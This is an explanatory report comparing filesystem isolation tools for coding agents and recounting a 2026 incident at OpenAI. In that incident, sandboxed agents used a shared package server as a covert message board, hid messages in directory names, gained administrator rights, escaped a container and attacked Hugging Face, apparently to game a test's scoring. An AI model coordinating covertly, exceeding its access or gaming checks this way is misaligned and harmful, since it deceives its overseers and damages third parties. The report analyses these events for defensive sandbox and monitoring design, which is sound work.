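Wang and Zheng measured BranchFS on a computer with a 6-core AMD Ryzen 5 5500U processor, 8 GB of memory and a solid-state disk, running Linux 6.17. Each figure is the median of ten runs. Creating a branch took about 0.3 milliseconds, whether the project had 100 files or 10,000, because BranchFS only has to make a folder. This excludes the time to start the command-line program. Commits and aborts took longer when more data had changed:

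| Changed data | Commit (milliseconds) | Abort (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 KB | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 100 KB | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 1 MB | 2.1 | 0.89 |

If the time keeps growing at this rate, committing one of Ana's attempts would take about 4 milliseconds. Copying her whole project at the test disk's write speed of 576 MB per second would take just under two seconds. That difference hardly matters for a ten-minute attempt, so BranchFS's speed mainly helps agents that create a branch at every step.

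BranchFS read a 50 MB file at 1,655 MB per second, compared with 8,800 MB per second when the file was read directly. A faster mode reached 7,236 MB per second, but according to Wang and Zheng's slides it needs administrator rights, which BranchFS was supposed to make unnecessary. Writing seemed faster than normal only because BranchFS does not wait for data to reach the disk until a commit.

Wang and Zheng consider these speeds sufficient, since an agent waits between 0.1 and 10 seconds for each answer from the model. But reading one large file is an easy test, and they did not measure builds, which may open thousands of small files. Their results show that branches add little overhead, but they report no trial with agents on real tasks, so it is unclear from their work whether branches help agents solve more problems.

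Keeping the first fix that passes is also risky if the tests are weak. A Python library that accompanies BranchFS can instead wait for all the attempts and commit the one with the highest score. Either way, three attempts use about three times as much model time as one. To reduce this, the library can start with a single attempt and add others only if the first fails.

### Overlays, worktrees and full copies

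Linux already has an overlay file system, which shows two folders as one. Brown calls them the lower and upper folders in *Overlay Filesystem*. Before a program changes a file from the lower folder, the kernel copies it to the upper one. The kernel records deletions with markers called whiteouts. Three attempts can share one lower folder, but each needs its own upper folder, and nobody may change the lower folder while an overlay uses it.

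An overlay has no commit command, so Ana would have to copy the winner's upper folder back herself. An ordinary copy would transfer the changed files but not apply the deletions. Wang and Zheng also object that mounting an overlay requires administrator rights. Brown describes an option that helps users mount one without those rights, but Wang and Zheng call such overlays fragile in their slides.

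Programmers more often use a git worktree, a second working folder with its own branch of the same repository. Claude Code can create one for each session. A new worktree contains only the files that git tracks, so it lacks the installed packages and ignored files such as .env, where many projects keep passwords and database addresses. Anthropic says Claude Code can copy chosen ignored files, but somebody still has to install the packages. Conductor, which also manages worktrees for agents, recommends a setup script for packages and databases.

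Sharing one packages folder between worktrees saves time, but it causes conflicts when two attempts need different versions of a package. workmux's *Git worktree caveats* therefore recommends a fresh installation in each worktree. Copying .env can also cause conflicts. If it contains the address of Ana's test database, all three attempts will change the same database.

A worktree also doesn't confine an agent. Claude Code blocks its own file editor from changing the main copy of the project, but it doesn't track which files a shell command writes, so a `cp` command can still overwrite Ana's files unless a sandbox prevents it. All worktrees use the same .git folder. If Ana permanently approves a command in one, the approval normally applies in the others.

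A full copy includes everything in the project but takes the most space. On disks that support it, a copy can share its data with the original until one of them changes. The experimental tool *rift*, from anomalyco, makes such copies, and its developers claim it can copy a 10 GB folder in less than 0.1 seconds.

The table compares the methods for Ana's three attempts.

| | BranchFS | Overlay | Git worktree | Full copy |
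|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra storage | about 6 MB | about 6 MB | tracked files and newly installed packages | about 3 GB |
| Ignored files and packages | included | included | missing at first | included |
| Returning the result | commit | copy files and repeat deletions | git merge | copy files and repeat deletions |
| Ports and database servers | shared | shared | shared | shared |

A private folder doesn't give an attempt its own network, so port conflicts remain possible with all four methods.

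### Reversible changes in Sandlock and AgentFS

Sandlock can make a single command reversible. If Ana runs `npm install` in Sandlock this way, she can preview the changes to her files and then apply them, discard them or keep them separately for inspection. By default, Sandlock's supervisor redirects the command's writes to a separate folder and combines that folder with the original files when the command reads. According to Wang and Zheng, Sandlock can also use BranchFS, which avoids involving the supervisor in every file operation and can limit how much a branch stores. They did not measure the speed of either method.

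AgentFS, made by the database company Turso, keeps an agent's changes in a SQLite database, which is a single ordinary file. Turso's *AgentFS with copy-on-write overlay filesystem* explains that the command `agentfs run claude` starts Claude Code with the current folder as a read-only base. New and changed files go into the database, which also has a table that records deletions. A user can join the session from a second terminal and look at the agent's files while the agent works.

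Turso's *Copy-on-Write Overlays* estimates that 1 MB of changes to a 10 GB project takes up about 1 MB. The user can list the changes and discard them by deleting the database that stores them. To keep them, the user has to apply them by hand or with a script. Turso suggests having the agent push its work as a git branch, which the user can review and merge as usual.

Turso's claim of "complete isolation" for AgentFS is true only of the project folder. AgentFS makes most other folders read-only, but leaves some writable so that programs keep working, including /tmp, npm's package cache and Claude Code's settings. Two sessions can still overwrite each other's temporary files, and deleting a session's database does not remove a harmful package from the cache.

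BranchFS covers only the folder that the user mounts, so /tmp and the rest of the home directory need separate protection. If the project contains a symbolic link to an absolute path outside the branch, an agent that edits through the link changes the real file at that path.

### Two results worth keeping

Branches suit Ana's three fixes because she needs only one of them. If one agent adds a refund page while another adds coupons, she wants both, but BranchFS would discard the work of whichever finished second. Freezing the original folder eliminates merge conflicts "by construction", as Wang and Zheng write, but only because BranchFS never merges two attempts.

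Ana could have the agents work one after the other or merge their work with git. Wang and Zheng plan to let BranchFS combine branches that changed different files. That rule would have accepted the faulty sale in the previous section, because the two agents had edited different files. Wang and Zheng also mention merging by meaning, but don't explain how it would work.

A losing attempt may also contain something useful, such as a new test that reproduces the wrong total. Somebody has to copy it out before BranchFS deletes the branch.

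### Messages, databases and running programs

Suppose each of the three agents tests the cart by sending an order confirmation to a real customer. Ana keeps one fix, but the customer has already received three messages. Deleting a branch also does not withdraw a package that an agent published or restore a remote database.

Wang and Zheng acknowledge this and suggest holding back outgoing requests until a branch commits. This could work for email, but the agent often needs a response before it can continue. For example, if it creates a test order and needs the order number for its next step, it can't wait for the commit. It is safer to give each attempt its own test services and no access to the real ones.

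Copying a large database for each attempt takes a lot of time and storage. *Branchable databases aren't ready for agentic workloads* (2026), from the Columbia University research group DAPLab, argues that agents need databases that can create thousands of lightweight branches without slowing down ordinary queries, and that no such system exists yet. DAPLab is building a benchmark to compare existing branchable databases.

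Running processes must be handled separately from files, since a failed attempt may leave a test server running. A launcher can put an attempt's processes in a cgroup and later stop the whole group. But if a process starts a child just before the launcher moves the parent into the cgroup, the child stays outside and keeps running when the group is stopped.

The proposed branch() call would create the branches and start their processes in one step, then end the other branches' processes when one branch commits. Wang and Zheng have a prototype that runs on a modified Linux kernel in a virtual machine, but its option to stop attempts from signalling each other has no effect yet. According to their own comparison, a PID namespace already terminates processes reliably and blocks signals from other attempts. They object that it needs administrator rights and an extra init process, but a user namespace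 avoids the need for those rights on systems that allow it. The case for a new system call is therefore weaker than the case for BranchFS.

Sometimes the user wants to copy running programs as well as files. According to DAPLab's *Statefork give agents a rewind button* (2026), saving a container as a new image keeps its files and packages but loses the open shell, background jobs and network connections. A virtual machine snapshot keeps much more. The design of branch() includes copying a process's memory, but the prototype can't do this yet. Wang and Zheng expect files to be enough for most current agents, which save their progress mainly in files. But an agent that had spent ten minutes loading data into a running Python program would have to load the data again in every branch.

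## The package server that connected separate sandboxes at OpenAI

Agents with separate copies of their files may still share remote services, and most need at least one such service to install software. In 2026, agents at OpenAI exchanged messages through a shared package server, although each ran in its own sandbox and OpenAI meant to keep them apart. Hundreds of them later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

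The server ran Artifactory, JFrog's program for storing software packages, and OpenAI operated its own copy for research. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August 2026. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the results of an outside inquiry in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

### Why the sandboxes shared a package server

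When an agent runs `pip install numpy`, the request goes to the company's package server. The server sends its copy of the package if it has one. Otherwise, it downloads the package from a public registry, keeps a copy and passes it on. If 10,000 agents each needed the same 200 MB of packages, they would download 2 TB from the internet without a shared cache, and the registry might refuse so many requests. A shared cache reduces the download to 200 MB, and later installations run at the speed of the company's own network.

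A package server also lets agents install software without a direct internet connection. OpenAI gives this and reliability as reasons for its design.

However, a server that downloads packages on request is hard to make strictly read-only. A request for a new package changes what the server stores and makes a machine with internet access act for one without. Artifactory also doesn't hide its users' activity from each other, according to Wijk and colleagues, so agents could see what other agents were installing.

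OpenAI's research sandboxes were containers, one for each run, with tools such as a shell, Python and a browser. OpenAI set their network access separately and varied it from task to task. At least some of the containers ran inside virtual machines, but OpenAI doesn't say whether several agents shared a virtual machine. Agents using different models and working on different evaluations could access the same messages, according to SC Media's *OpenAI reveals agents planned ‘collective attacks’ via secret ‘message board’* (2026).

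### From a note in May to an outage in July

On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it couldn't reach. It tried and failed to reach the internet through Artifactory, and left a file on the server in the process. Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't access. It reasoned that an agent in a different sandbox might have the file, so it left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"

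Other agents began finding such notes on 13 May and added their own. OpenAI had given them a shared login for installing packages, which its timeline calls a "reader" credential. The login also let them write to the server, so they didn't need to exploit a flaw.

By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the server, partly by using information that other agents had posted. At about the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. A month later, agents gained administrator rights on the server. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to an evaluation whose agents were exchanging messages through Artifactory. The staff on call advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

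Heavy use by the agents made the server unavailable late on 4 July. The next day, responders found that somebody had gained control of it, and OpenAI took it offline. OpenAI brought a rebuilt server online on 6 July. It also stopped giving new sandboxes the shared login, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the kinds of request agents could make. The leaders responsible for incident response were responding to a break-in and did not yet understand that agents had been communicating through the server. The messages had started weeks before any agent broke in, and other staff had seen them at least twice.

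### The second message board

OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. On 8 July agents reached the internet through the new server, and by that afternoon they had a new message board. OpenAI dates the first message to 16:01 UTC. Wijk and colleagues also found a board active before 17:00, but they date the board agents used most to about 23:00.

OpenAI removed only one of the agents' ways of posting messages after the July outage, although Fortune (2026) reports that it revoked their ability to post. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents then wrote their messages in the names of directories instead of in files, which they could do with the permissions they needed to install packages.

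Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. A directory name holds little text, so the agents split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces and created a directory for each piece. They shared about 6,000 files this way.

The board also kept information after the agent that wrote it had stopped. The agent that started the main board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The newer agent then coordinated hundreds of others. When a container was reset, the agent in it lost its recent memory, but its messages stayed on the server.

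Rebuilding the server deleted the old messages but did not undo what a model had learned from using them. Most of the agents on the new board ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI began training on 11 June, according to Willison. Part of that training took place while the first board existed. OpenAI found that the training had rewarded some agents for communicating through improvised channels, and thinks this probably made them more likely to think of using Artifactory in July.

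### From the message board to Hugging Face

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can use a given flaw to attack a program. Some of its tasks may be impossible. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no model at OpenAI had solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

One agent found working Hugging Face logins on the internet and posted them on the board. About 700 agents joined the attack, which breached parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked, so they could make the answers look legitimate.

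When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them took part. Some might have attacked Hugging Face without the board, but they would have had to find the logins and work out the methods separately. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached goals that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time.

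### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI set the period they could investigate, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all their evidence dates from 7 July or later. Their investigation did not cover the messages in May, the later attack on OpenAI's systems or the company's remedies. They can therefore confirm much of what happened on the second board but not how the first board developed.

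OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the researchers' report. The researchers say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they mention it. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that they considered METR's relationships with AI companies when deciding on wording and redactions, but they stand by their findings.

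The researchers had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. They couldn't read all of these, so they relied heavily on agents using GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself taken part in the attack. These agents made several mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. The message count is probably more reliable than the explanations of why agents acted as they did, because it comes from entries stored on the server.

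Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report omits the prompt it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues say the instructions allowed the agents to use only the intended flaw against the target. Without the full prompt, outsiders can't check what OpenAI told the agents about the package server.

### Would a virtual machine for each agent have prevented this?

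Giving every OpenAI agent its own microVM would not have prevented the message board. The agents would still have installed packages from the same server, where they could leave notes for each other. Each microVM would have been working correctly, because its agent would have contacted only a server it was allowed to use.

Blocking the server would have stopped the agents' messages, but it would also have kept the agents from installing packages from it. A proxy that checks only the destination would have allowed the messages, as Cowork's proxy allowed stolen files to go to api.anthropic.com.

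On 9 July, two agents separately gained administrator rights in the virtual machines that held their sandboxes. The second then tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked it, so it reached the internet through Artifactory instead. A stronger sandbox might have kept this agent inside its container, but the boundary around each agent mattered little for internet access, because other agents had already reached the internet through Artifactory the day before.

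A separate kernel could have helped at a later stage. On 19 July, agents exploited a known Linux kernel flaw to escape a container running Artifactory, and from there they reached other OpenAI systems. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* advises against running untrusted programs on a shared kernel and warns that agents can exploit even a permission as harmless as creating a directory. A microVM avoids the shared kernel but does not stop agents from exploiting such permissions.

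Sharing the server also exposed the software that agents received to tampering. In July, an agent got Artifactory to store the agent's container image under the name of a trusted one. A machine that requested the trusted image could then have run the agent's version, even if that machine had its own kernel. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did so.

On 19 July, agents based on a different research model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the cache, and used them to regain administrator rights. Deleting each sandbox after its run does not prevent this if its files remain on a server that later sandboxes can read.

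### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July, after discovering evidence that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running. It also disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages. It required all workloads in that research environment to run in microVMs, which at first had no outgoing network access. OpenAI blocked the workloads' access to Artifactory and later removed Artifactory from the environment.

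OpenAI's longer-term plan allows high-risk sandboxes to connect only to a service that provides cached internet content. Two independent sets of network controls, one at the sandbox and one for the whole cluster, are supposed to prevent other connections. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still reach.

Removing Artifactory stops agents from exchanging messages through it, but the cached internet service OpenAI now plans to use is also shared. In May, agents with access to an earlier web cache used it to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI doesn't say whether one sandbox can change what another sees in the planned service. If so, agents may be able to exchange messages there as well.

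The company is also expanding automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. If they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. That is plausible, but it is easier to build a monitor for an incident that has already happened.

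JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) puts more emphasis on repairing flaws quickly, and says OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. Quick repairs help against break-ins, but the agents in May wrote their messages with a valid login. JFrog also warns that a leftover upload login can become a "shared memory space between agents", but removing the shared login in July did not prevent the second board.

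### Safer ways to supply packages

OpenAI has not published the cost of its changes, but we can roughly estimate what different methods would require, again assuming 10,000 agents that each need 200 MB of packages.

A read-only mirror contains packages copied in advance. It accepts no uploads and downloads nothing on request, so it needs no internet connection while agents are using it. The company still downloads the common 200 MB only once, but it also has to store packages that agents might need and update them regularly. Agents can't get packages that are missing from the mirror. The mirror must also hide its logs and download counts from agents, because an agent could otherwise send a message by requesting certain packages. Agents might still signal by slowing the server down, the kind of unintended channel in Lampson's confinement problem, but sharing a large file that way would take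 a long time.

With one cache per run, an agent can write to its cache without any other agent seeing the result. If each cache starts empty, the company must again download 2 TB. If each cache program uses 100 MB of memory, running all 10,000 at once takes 1 TB. Copy-on-write can reduce the downloads and storage by giving every cache the same read-only starting copy. But if the caches can fetch new packages from the internet, an agent may still be able to escape its sandbox through its own cache.

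With a fixed package list, the packages each task requires are chosen in advance and installed in the sandbox's image. The sandbox then needs no package server during the run, and results are easier to reproduce. At ten minutes per task, preparing lists for ExploitGym's 898 tasks would take about 150 hours, and the lists would need updating when tasks changed. The company would also have to check that each task can be solved with its list, because a missing package can make a task impossible, and impossible tasks led many of OpenAI's agents to look for other routes.

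Monitoring lets the company keep a more flexible server, but staff have to respond to the alarms. If one run in 1,000 raises a false alarm, 10,000 runs produce ten, and each may take staff half an hour or interrupt an evaluation. Monitoring also detects a problem only after it has happened. With OpenAI's two 30-minute limits, staff might pause an evaluation an hour after detection. By then the second board's first messages would already have been readable, but most of the 70,000 messages would not yet have been written. On 27 June the tools did raise an alarm, but the staff on call let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it.

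The table compares the four options, assuming that each works as intended.

| | Messages through the server | Internet access through the server | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only mirror | only slow, indirect signals | prevented if the mirror is offline | storage, updates, missing packages |
| One cache per run | prevented | possible if the cache can download | repeated downloads, memory |
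| Fixed package list | no server | no server | preparation, larger images, missing packages |
| Monitoring | detected after they start | detected after it starts | staff time, interrupted runs |

Agents in a cyber evaluation are supposed to find and exploit flaws, so a fixed list or an offline mirror seems worth the inconvenience. A company could add monitoring to either. Ordinary coding agents need new packages more often, so a separate cache for each run may suit them better. They could then share finished work through a repository set up for that purpose, as Carlini's compiler agents did.

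### Can better sandboxes keep up?

Cotra thinks better security is necessary but not enough. In the Axios article *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, published the week after the two reports, she calls focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle". She argues that agents will be more capable in six months and will look for new gaps if they still want to cheat. She wants common standards for AI companies and a better understanding of how to train models that aren't motivated to cheat.

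Her argument is strongest where agents need complicated services, since nobody can find every flaw in those services beforehand. It is weaker where a company can remove the service. A more capable agent may find another flaw in Artifactory, but it can't leave a note on a server its sandbox can't reach. Useful agents usually need some services, though, and OpenAI's agents found several ways to write to just one of them.

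In OpenAI's own preliminary experiments after the incident, agents were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software from its public products. The experiments didn't measure how often agents left each other messages. Even if the same reduction had applied to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, about seven would still have taken part, and a single agent had been enough to start the main message board.
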